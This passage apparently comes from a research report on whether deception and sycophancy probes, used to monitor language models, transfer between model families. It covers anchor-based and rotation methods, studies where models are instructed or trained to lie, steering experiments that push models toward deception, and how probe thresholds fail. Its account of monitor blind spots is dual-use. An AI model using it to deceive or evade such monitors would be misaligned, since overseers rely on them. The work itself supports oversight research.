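| Deceptive 2 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0.95, −0.32, −0.71 |
| Honest 1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −0.95, 0.32, 0.71 |
| Honest 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −0.32, 0.95, −0.71 |

In either model, a probe that subtracts the second cosine from the first gives about 1.3 for both deceptive examples and −1.3 for both honest ones.

Centering matters here because a cosine does not depend on length. Before centering, the first deceptive example in A is (3, 0) and the first honest one is (1, 0). They point in the same direction, so they have the same cosine with every anchor and no probe could separate them.

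The method works only if the angles between inputs are roughly the same in both models. Moschella and colleagues checked this for about 20,000 English words in two separately trained sets of word vectors. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in coordinates relative to 300 anchors.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

The second method keeps the source's probe and rotates its direction into the target's coordinates. After centering, let aᵢ be anchor i's activation in the source and bᵢ its activation in the target. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix R that minimizes

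Σ ‖bᵢ − R aᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition means that R can rotate or reflect the activations but can't stretch them. Because R aᵢ always has the same length as aᵢ, minimizing these distances is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the dot products bᵢ·(R aᵢ). *Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the exact solution, which Peter Schönemann published in 1966:

M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ = U S Vᵀ, and R = U Vᵀ

Singular value decomposition factors M into U S Vᵀ, where Vᵀ is a rotation or reflection, S is a stretch along perpendicular axes, and U is another rotation or reflection. Procrustes drops S and keeps U Vᵀ.

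In the example above, the centered anchors are (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −2) in A, and (−1, 2), (−1, −2) and (2, 0) in B. The rows of M are (0, −6) and (8, 0), and its stretches are 8 and 6. Setting both stretches to 1 gives a matrix R with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R sends (x, y) to (−y, x), the quarter turn that relates the models. It sends A's probe direction, (2, 0), to (0, 2), the direction of B's own probe, so the AUROC of A's probe on B rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

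*Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) points out that researchers have to know which anchors match, but this is easy when they run both models on the same sentences. If the models' widths differ, R isn't square. After centering, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions, and R preserves lengths and angles only within those. R drops any part of the probe's direction that lies outside them.

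A transferred probe can fail even when the anchors line up well, either because the models represent the concept differently or because the anchors didn't cover the directions the probe uses.

### Transfer through anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026) of Qualcomm AI Research tested the first method in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector, so they didn't have to decide which layer in one model corresponds to which in another. They measured the angle between each example's vector and each anchor's. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces each example from 131,072 numbers to 300 or 600, depending on the task.

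They used three kinds of task:

- In the trivia task, models answered multiple-choice questions from three datasets. Just before the answer, one probe predicted which option the model would pick and another predicted which option was correct.
- In the safety task, each model wrote its own replies to prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The probe predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label a reply unsafe.
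- In the math task, the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens of a model's solution whether the final answer would be correct.

The first two tasks used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several of these models solved too few math problems, so the math task used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each target model, Bakker and Louizos picked the source model whose probe worked best on the other available source models, without using the target's labels.

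They report how much of the AUROC above chance survives:

share kept = (AUROC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

For the math task, this is (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5), or 88.1%. The other rows are averages over the datasets in each task.

| What the probe predicts | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will pick | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
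| Option that is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe reply | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Correct math solution | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance in each setting, but they lost more when the researchers allowed only a few false alarms.

Ordinary probes didn't transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe for one will run on the other without alignment. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.480 on the trivia tasks and 0.497 on the safety task, where 0.5 is chance. Individual trivia averages ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, roughly as one would expect if the two models' coordinates were unrelated. With anchors, the trivia average for this pair rose to 0.940.

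Probes transferred only slightly better within a family than between families, with average AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.808 on the safety task. The choice of source model mattered more. Mistral's probe averaged only 0.664 on the other models, while their probes averaged 0.844 on Mistral. On BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B's probe reached 0.829 on Mistral, but Mistral's reached only 0.429 on Llama. A researcher who tested only one direction could have concluded that the two models share a representation of unsafe replies or that they don't, depending on the direction.

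The overall similarity between two models also poorly predicted how well probes transferred between them. Bakker and Louizos measured this similarity by comparing the distances between anchors in each model, much as representational similarity analysis does. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, its rank correlation with the average AUROC after transfer was only 0.146.

### Two failures

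The first failure was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With two options per question, probes for the correct option had an average AUROC of 0.464 when moved to Llama-3.2-3B, even though that model's own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B also answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly, the lowest share of the six models. Across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between the target model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes moved to it was 0.976.

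One possible explanation is that the transferred probes partly detect which option the model is about to pick. This is a good guide to the correct option in a model that usually answers correctly, and the first row of the table shows that it transfers almost perfectly. It is nearly useless in a model that is right 55.8% of the time. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring the transferred probes only on questions the target gets wrong. If it is right, the probes should rank the wrong options above the correct ones.

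The second failure involved GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from outside the pools. When Bakker and Louizos transferred a probe for correct math solutions to it, the AUROC was 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own labels reached 0.787. The activations therefore contained the information, but the transferred probe didn't detect it. GPT-OSS-20B was the only external model in the math test and the only one with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of the model's subnetworks. Bakker and Louizos couldn't tell whether the design caused the failure. It doesn't prevent transfer in general, since transferred probes for the correct trivia option averaged 0.944 on the same model.

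### Transfer by rotation

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested orthogonal Procrustes on six models from four families: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model served as a source for each of the others, which gives 30 pairs. The anchors were 600 unlabeled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, about 60% of the way through the layers, so the probes used no activations from text the model wrote.

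The table shows median results for mean-difference probes on the 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models.

| What the probe distinguishes | Target's own probe | Rotated probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Dangerous requests and safe ones that sound dangerous | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard and easy math problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True and false answers | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

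The rotated probes kept 94 to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC in the first three rows, which concern properties of the prompt. The shares were similar for the 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo, at 94 to 99% in the first three rows and 87% in the last.

These percentages depend on which probe the researchers compare the rotated one with. For true and false answers, a logistic probe trained on the target model did better than the mean-difference probe in the table, and the rotated probe kept only 74% when compared with the logistic probe. The rotated probes did about as well as a new probe trained on 4 to 57 labeled examples from the target, depending on the task. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining when the original texts are still available.

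Rotation beat relative representations in their tests. With logistic probes, the median AUROC over the four tasks was 0.820 for Procrustes rotation and 0.712 for Bakker and Louizos's relative representations. But the comparison used SQuAD anchors throughout, whereas Bakker and Louizos had taken their anchors from each task's own dataset. The choice of anchors matters. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with unlabeled TruthfulQA examples raised the rotated probes' AUROC on true and false answers from 0.806 to 0.857, partly because the anchors then had the same format as the test.

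### Why better-fitting maps transferred worse

Alpman and Altun also tried maps more flexible than the Procrustes rotation, including neural networks and ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Every flexible map they tried fit the anchors better but transferred probes worse. With 20,000 anchors, ridge regression explained 66% of the variation in held-out anchor activations, while Procrustes explained 41%, even when it could also rescale all activations by one factor. But probes transferred with ridge regression had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.891 for Procrustes.

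An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one coordinate stores the topic of a sentence and another stores the concept of interest. Among the anchors, the topic coordinate has a variance of 100 and the concept coordinate has a variance of 1, because neutral sentences hardly differ in the concept. The target's value for each coordinate is the source's value plus noise with a variance of 4. To predict the source's values from the target's, least-squares regression multiplies each coordinate by

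variance / (variance + noise)

This factor is 100/104 = 0.96 for the topic and 1/5 = 0.2 for the concept. A source probe with weights of 0.6 on the topic and 0.8 on the concept effectively becomes one with weights of 0.58 and 0.16, so it now responds mostly to topic. The regression has lowered its average error on the anchors by shrinking the concept coordinate, which the probe relies on most. A rotation would have left both weights unchanged.

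Alpman and Altun found this pattern in the real models. A quarter of the directions carried 97.3% of the variation among the anchors, but 39.6% of the math probe's squared weight lay outside them. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of directions about seven times as much as the strongest quarter.

Tuned logistic probes transferred worse than mean-difference probes for a related reason. Logistic regression can put a lot of weight on directions in which the activations vary little, and those directions matched less well between models than high-variance ones. Tuning the probe on the source model encourages this because low-variance directions may help separate the classes there. On dangerous and safe requests, tuned logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.911 after transfer, compared with 0.970 for mean-difference probes.

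More training data could even make transfer worse. Alpman and Altun trained a probe with a method that, like logistic regression, gives weight to low-variance directions. When they increased the number of TruthfulQA training examples from 30 to 300, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.889 on its own model but fell from 0.719 to 0.625 on other models. The extra examples had helped the probe learn features specific to the source model.

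This doesn't explain every result. The researchers had predicted that the advantage of mean-difference probes would shrink as the training sets grew, but it didn't on any of the four tasks. When they trained probes on one set of prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) and tested them on another, logistic probes transferred better. Even so, tuning a deception probe for maximum accuracy on Llama may make it less likely to work on Gemma.

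### Equal performance without equal directions

Alpman and Altun rotated a source model's probe into the target model's coordinates, which makes its cosine with the target's own probe meaningful. For hard versus easy math problems, the cosine was about 0.13, an angle of more than 80°, but the rotated probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC.

Different probe directions can work equally well when several features correlate with the label. Suppose a model stores one number for whether a problem involves geometry and another for whether it contains long formulas. In the test set, both numbers are 1 for every hard problem and 0 for every easy one. Probes with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both have an AUROC of 1.0, although their cosine similarity is 0. They would disagree about an easy geometry problem with short formulas.

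Some of the mismatch is noise, because there were only 108 training problems. Two mean-difference directions from separate halves of those problems had a cosine of 0.78 within one model. The 600 anchors also missed part of the direction. After correcting for both, Alpman and Altun still got a cosine of only 0.21 for the math problems, compared with 0.63 for harmful requests. Two random directions in spaces this wide would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the math directions are related, but most of what each probe responds to is different.

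Probes with equal AUROCs can also rank the same problems differently. Both math probes had an AUROC of about 0.78, so each made many mistakes, possibly on different problems. To claim that the two probes measure the same thing, researchers would need to compare the probes' scores on each problem, especially on problems where only some of the features that usually occur together are present.

Combining sources may help isolate what the models share. When Alpman and Altun averaged the rotated directions from several other families, the result was closer to the target's own direction than a typical single source was. For true and false answers, the median AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.821, compared with 0.865 for the target's own probes. Averaging would have this effect if each family's probe contained a shared part and a family-specific part, because it would cancel some of the family-specific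 part.

### Properties of the input and properties of conduct

Whether a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions depends only on the prompt, so the label is the same for every model, and a probe for it can transfer if the models represent the prompt similarly. But the right label for whether a model will comply can differ between models given the same prompt, so a probe for conduct has to detect what the particular model is doing or about to do.

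Alpman and Altun tested whether probes for sycophancy, defined as changing an answer to match the user's stated opinion, transfer between models. They used two Qwen and two Gemma models, with prompts about 32 claims. Mean-difference probes had an average AUROC of 0.781 on the models they were trained on and 0.707 after transfer. The AUROC of logistic probes fell further, from 0.822 to 0.624.

The models often behaved differently on the same prompts. Where the user pushed against the answer that both models in a pair would otherwise give, the two models made the same choice about whether to give in 69.8% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

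κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With chance agreement of about 59%, κ is (0.698 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or 0.26.

To see how much this disagreement mattered, Alpman and Altun also scored the source's probe on the source's own activations but with the target's behavior as the labels. These are the average AUROCs for mean-difference probes:

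| Activations | Probe | Labels | Prompts where the user opposed both models | All 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | Source's behavior | 0.913 | 0.781 |
| Source | Source | Target's behavior | 0.800 | 0.758 |
| Target | Source, rotated | Target's behavior | 0.798 | 0.707 |
| Target | Target | Target's behavior | 0.913 | 0.781 |

(The first and last rows match because every model served equally often as source and target.)

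On the prompts where the user opposed both models, almost all of the probe's loss in performance appears as soon as the labels change, before the probe is moved to the other model. Alpman and Altun attribute 98% of the loss on these prompts to the models behaving differently, and almost none to the rotation. Over all 300 prompts, differences in behavior account for only 31% of the loss, and the rest comes from moving the direction.

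The 98% figure is a reason to doubt that the probe transferred as a measure of conduct. Suppose each model stores a number x that is 1 when it is about to give in, and that model A gives in on the first of two prompts and model B on the second. If A's probe reads x and the rotation carries it over correctly, it will read B's x and classify B correctly on both prompts, even though the models behaved differently. Differences in behavior lower the transferred probe's accuracy only if it responds to something else that is the same in both models, such as how insistent the user sounds.

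The second and third rows of the table point to this problem. On the prompts where the user opposed both models, the rotated probe predicted the target's behavior from the target's activations with an AUROC of 0.798. The source's probe did as well, at 0.800, without using the target at all. Reading the target's activations with the rotated probe therefore added nothing on average, although the target's own probe shows that those activations contained more information. This result comes from only four models and 32 claims, so it may not hold more widely.

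Probes for some kinds of conduct do transfer. Bakker and Louizos's probes for which option a model will pick kept 99.1% of their performance. The models often picked different options on TruthfulQA, so the probes can't have been relying only on the question. But this case is unusually easy. The activation just before an answer has to determine the next token, and Murphy and Brostow found that models represent upcoming words in much the same way, up to a rotation. A tendency to give in to the user is less directly tied to the next token, so probes for it may not transfer as well.

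The safety and math tasks fall in between. Both sets of labels depend on what the target wrote, but an unsafe reply may be recognizable from its text, and a wrong solution may be predictable from the problem's difficulty. A probe could therefore transfer well on either task by reading the text the model has processed so far.

Deception is something a model does, as the example about the capital of Australia showed. When both models read the same transcripts, the deception is in the text rather than in either model's behavior, so a probe that transfers well in such a test may only be detecting text that looks deceptive.

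A stricter test would use prompts on which the models behave differently. Suppose researchers find 50 prompts on which only Llama lies and 50 on which only Gemma lies. They build a probe on Llama, move it to Gemma, and apply it to Gemma's activations before the reply starts, so that the wording of the reply can't affect the score. The probe's AUROC for detecting Gemma's lies will be close to 1 if it detects that the model is about to lie, and close to 0 if it detects the kind of prompt that makes Llama lie, because it will then score the first 50 prompts higher in Gemma too.

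## Does a deception direction from one family work in another?

Nobody seems to have run that stricter test, but one paper, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), has moved deception probes directly between model families. It used three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B.

### Probes moved between three small models

Nyoma asked each model questions on 24 facts from geography, science and history. The questions were asked directly to get honest answers, and within a fiction game to get lies. In the game, the true answer was wrong and the model was told to stay in character. Nyoma then represented each activation as a list of its cosines with the activations of 48 neutral anchor prompts, as in the relative representations described earlier. Nyoma trained a logistic probe on one model's lists and applied it to another's.

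The six transfers had AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 with 24 examples per class. That is too large to rank the model pairs, but every transfer was far above chance.

The probes could have learned the wording of the fiction game, so Nyoma collected more lies with a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. The mean AUROC was 0.873 when only the game changed and 0.821 when the family changed too, so changing the family lowered it by only about 0.05.

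However, both games also tell the model to say something false, and the direct questions don't. A probe that detects this instruction would transfer well whether or not the model lies, because properties of the prompt transfer easily between families, as Alpman and Altun found. In another experiment, Nyoma used a good control for this, a cooperative game in which the model helps a teammate by telling the truth, but the paper doesn't report how the cross-family probes score it.

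Nyoma also does not report how often the models lied in the cross-family test. In an earlier experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B both knew the answer and lied about it for only 18 of 30 facts, and Nyoma dropped the rest.

Another problem is that the instructions to lie make the deceptive prompts longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. The AUROC of Qwen's probe on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

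With the honest prompts padded, the AUROC would have stayed the same if the probe detected only deception, and dropped to about 0.5 if it detected only length. Phi-3's AUROC was near 0, which means the probe scored almost every padded honest prompt as more deceptive than almost every lie. The filler itself probably pushed Phi-3's activations toward the "deceptive" side. Nyoma couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the filler and treats Phi-3 as unresolved, so Qwen and SmolLM2 are the only pair of families whose result held up under the length control.

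### A comparison that needs no anchors

*Rift* also compares families using residual rank, which measures how widely the activations for a prompt spread over different directions:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, in descending order, measure how far the activations extend along perpendicular directions. If the first eight add up to 84% of the total, the residual rank is 0.16. Rotating the activation space doesn't change the singular values, so this measure avoids the problem of different coordinates.

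Lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers to the same questions for all 18 facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 in Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 in Phi-3-mini. In the bluffing game, where the models invented their own lies, the residual rank was also higher than in the cooperative game for all 24 facts in Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 in Phi-3-mini.

Residual rank is consistently higher for lies than for honest answers, but longer prompts raise it too. Padding the honest prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B raised their average from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies. However, the padding only repeated "Note:", which should add less spread than a varied instruction of the same length. In the smallest model, made-up answers to questions it couldn't answer also had a higher residual rank than honest ones (0.208 against 0.176), so the measure isn't specific to lying.

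*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) found less agreement for a related concept, whether an answer is faithful to a given context. It used scores for individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The scores for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.10. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment raised it to 0.31, which was still below the level within a family.

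### The same recipe in several families

More studies build a separate deception probe for each family, so high scores in every family are weak evidence that the families share a concept of deception.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model.

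But almost any two fine-tuned copies may be this easy to tell apart. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on random data unrelated to honesty, probes separated them with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Zolfaghari argues that this "fingerprint" is largely distinct from the honesty signal, because the directions for the two had an average cosine below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because if fine-tuning leaves a different accidental fingerprint on each pair of copies, the honest and dishonest pair's fingerprint would also be nearly perpendicular to the random pair's.

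Rewording the questions reduced the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. The study also doesn't claim that the dishonest copies retained the right answers. It repeats a method for detecting falsehoods that models were trained to give, and doesn't test for a shared concept of deception.

The lie-detection experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* also uses the same method on Llama 70B, Qwen 72B, Mistral 24B and Gemma 27B. With the most data and access, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies like those in their training data, but 0.67 on other kinds of lies. Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47 on lies in which a model switches to a wrong answer under a harmful prompt.

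Classifiers that saw only the question and the reply scored from 0.78 on Mistral's instructed lies to 0.91 on Gemma's. Much of the probes' success could therefore come from the text, even if the models represent deception differently. The narrow training set could likewise explain the shared failure in Llama and Mistral.

Al Zami and colleagues tried two recipes on the same four models, neither of which needs labeled lies:

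- The persona direction is the average activation while a model plays deceptive characters, minus the average while it plays honest ones.
- The knowledge direction contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, such as private details about real places. The researchers insert the same denials of knowledge after both kinds of question, so a denial is false only when the model knows the answer.

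The persona direction was tested on several datasets of lies, which differed somewhat between models. The knowledge direction was tested on false and honest denials with the same wording. On these denials, 97.5% of random directions scored no higher than the value in the last column.

| Model | Persona direction, average AUROC | Knowledge direction, AUROC on denials | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
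| Llama | 0.899 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen | 0.441 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma | 0.900 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona direction failed on Qwen. Al Zami and colleagues suspected this was because Qwen stayed fully in character in only 28% of its responses. Moving the role-play instructions into the user's message raised that share to 69%, the same as Llama's, but the direction still did worse than an ordinary probe. The knowledge direction didn't clearly work on Gemma, although Gemma's test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence.

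Even where the persona direction works, it may track how deceptive characters talk rather than deception itself. On Llama's identically worded denials, it scored 0.721, within the range of random directions. The study didn't test one model's direction in another, so the successes don't show that Llama's and Gemma's directions match. The failures are also ambiguous, because Qwen could represent deception much as Llama does but play dishonest characters differently.

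The same method of training a detector can also carry over to new data better in one family than in another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports on detectors trained on the MASK benchmark and tested on DolusChat. The Llama detectors transferred reasonably well, but the Qwen detectors wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of deceptive ones.

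### Why a direction that reads well may steer badly

If a direction from Llama made Gemma lie, that would be stronger evidence of a shared concept than accurate classification. Steering tests this by changing each activation h as the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. Researchers can also ablate the direction, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along v. If the model's deceptive behavior depends on that direction, ablating it should change how often the model deceives.

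A good probe direction can be a poor choice for steering even when the model uses the concept. Suppose a model's activations are (T + N, N), where T is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and N depends on the topic. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels N and leaves T. The mean difference between lies and honest answers on the same topics is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) raises T by 1 without changing N. Adding (0.5, −0.5), which points along the probe, also raises T by 1, but it lowers N by 0.5 and so changes the topic.

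Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, found this split in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For both truthfulness and sentiment, they tested a range of directions between those two extremes. To make the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

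The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

They then moved both kinds of direction between the three families, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering direction is a change in the activation, so they mapped it from the source to the target. A probe takes activations as input, so they mapped the target's activations back into the source's space and applied the source's probe there.

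Across 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and this share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases. So two families can look more alike when researchers detect a concept with a probe than when they try to steer with it.

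The gap is less certain than it looks from those figures. AUROC can't exceed 1, which hides some of the loss in a very accurate probe. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and were ahead in nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, so poor translation may explain part of the lost steering effect. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

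### Does steering make models deceive?

Nyoma tried to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B with the average difference between its activations for lies and honest answers. The model didn't give a specific, plausible false answer for any of the eight test facts. The method at first seemed to work because the correct word disappeared from all eight answers, but the model was writing incoherent fiction, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Subtracting the direction from lies didn't restore the truth in any of the eight cases either.

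Nyoma's conclusion that deception is readable but not writable in these models is too broad for evidence from one model and eight facts. Zero successes in eight attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, and another direction or method might have worked better. Nyoma also didn't steer one model with another's direction, so the result is weak evidence about whether families share a causal mechanism.

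Zolfaghari's steering results were inconclusive for a similar reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of answers were incorrect without steering. Steering toward the dishonest copy raised this to 80%, and steering equally strongly away from it raised it to 78%. Much of the inspected text had broken down into repeated words, so the higher error rates probably reflect damage to the model.

Al Zami and colleagues had more success with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 27 role-play scenarios, each with an unfavorable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the persona direction reduced the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means full disclosure. Two random directions didn't have this effect, and the direction from an instruction-based probe lowered the score by only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. The persona direction may have worked by making the model talk like a deceptive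 character. A single AI model scored all the answers, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on the other three models.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) also reports a causal effect. Jointly steering two features labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" had significantly larger effects than steering control pairs. But *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found, as Nyoma did, that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it.

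### One recipe, different causal effects

The clearest comparison of causal effects between families concerns capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested five Qwen2.5 and three Llama models on trivia questions. They used mean-difference directions built from cases where the same model abandoned its answer to a question after one objection but kept it after another.

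The researchers decided in advance that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to be usable. Only the models with 7 billion parameters or more reached this threshold. The researchers then ablated the direction in three models and measured how often each switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switches, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
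| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B switched about a quarter less often, while Llama showed no benefit. Aamir and Bin Adil think this is because Llama's direction was a weaker probe. With three models, a difference between the families could equally explain it. Ablating the direction in Qwen2.5-14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720, would have helped tell these explanations apart, but they postponed that run to save money. The software used for ablation also produced repetitive text in 13% of Llama's responses, with or without the ablation.

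The models' behavior gives another reason to doubt that capitulation is the same thing in both families. Qwen2.5-7B gave in more often to a plain objection than to an emotional one, and Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite. Directions built from each model's own capitulations may therefore capture different reactions to the user.

### Steering one model with another's direction

Steering can work across families when the goal is to change the subject of a text. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, started with labeled sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. They used orthogonal Procrustes to translate combinations of these features into other models, then checked how much more often the steered text expressed the chosen concept:

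f = 100 × (share with steering − share without) / (1 − share without)

If 20% of texts expressed the concept before steering and 60% afterwards, f would be 100 × (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 50. Averaged over ten concepts, f was 24 for GPT-2 and 25 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with less than 2 for random directions. Steering several layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once raised f to 85.

One example combines features for "secrets and deception", and adding this combination to Llama shifts its text toward that theme. But a steered model could write an honest essay about spies and still count as a success.

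In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also transferred steering directions, but between two sizes of Gemma. Their hypothesis applies to models with the same tokenizer and training data, so their success is weak evidence about transfer between Llama and Gemma.

A causal test for deception would map Llama's deception direction into Gemma's activation space and add it to Gemma's activations while Gemma answers questions it normally gets right. To show that the direction transfers, Gemma would have to give fluent, plausible lies more often than it does with random directions that disturb unrelated text equally. Researchers would also need to test Gemma's own deception direction for comparison, because a weak effect could mean that no single direction makes Gemma lie. The search for this report found no such experiment.

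### Larger models and unprompted lies

The transfer results suggest that some small models probably represent instructed lying in partly similar ways, although they may share a representation of the instruction rather than of lying itself. I found no test that transfers a deception direction between families of large or recent models. The largest model in Nyoma's cross-family test has 3.8 billion parameters, and the studies of models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters built a new direction for each model.

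There is even less evidence about models that deceive without being told to. Such lies are hard to collect from small models. When Nyoma put social pressure on Qwen without giving it permission to role-play, it gave a false answer about only one of 27 facts that it could otherwise state correctly.

Models trained to deceive without an instruction are the nearest substitute, and results on them vary from model to model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which probes trained on instructed lies worked on one such model but failed on another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt and tested their knowledge direction in versions of Llama and Mistral trained to deny knowing the user's gender. Its AUROC was 0.861 on Llama, slightly above the top of the random range (0.824), and 0.440 on Mistral, which is worse than guessing.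 Each model was fine-tuned separately, so the difference could come from how well each learned the secret rather than from how the two families represent deception.

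## Can an alarm threshold be carried from one model to another?

Even if a deception direction works in another model family, someone has to choose a threshold before it can be used to raise alarms. Reusing the old model's threshold can fail badly, even when the probe ranks the new model's responses as well as it ranked the old one's.

### Why a good ranking isn't enough

Without measurement invariance, a shift or stretch in the scores can ruin a shared threshold while leaving the AUROC unchanged.

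Suppose a probe's scores on model A's honest responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores on deceptive responses follow one with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the honest responses and 91% of the deceptive ones. Now suppose model B's scores are A's multiplied by 1.2, plus 0.5. The AUROC is 0.98 in both models. But B's honest scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so A's threshold is only (1.645 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 0.95 standard deviations above their mean, and it flags about 17% of B's honest responses.

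Using B's threshold on A is the opposite mistake, and it is harder to notice because it causes few false alarms. B's 5% threshold is 0.5 + 1.2 × 1.645 = 2.47. On A, that threshold flags only 0.7% of honest responses, but it catches 70% of deceptive responses, compared with 91% at A's own threshold.

Aligning the two activation spaces with a Procrustes rotation doesn't solve this problem, because a rotation can't stretch or shrink anything. If B's activations are more spread out than A's along the probe's direction, B's scores will be too. Researchers could rescale B's scores to match A's mean and spread, but this works only if the two score distributions have the same shape. Setting a new threshold directly from B's scores is safer.

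### Setting a new threshold

For a 5% false positive rate, researchers would:

1. Collect harmless examples from the new model that resemble what the monitor will see in use.
2. Score them with the probe, using the same layer, tokens and averaging as the monitor.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores.
4. Measure the false positive rate on other harmless examples that played no part in step 3.

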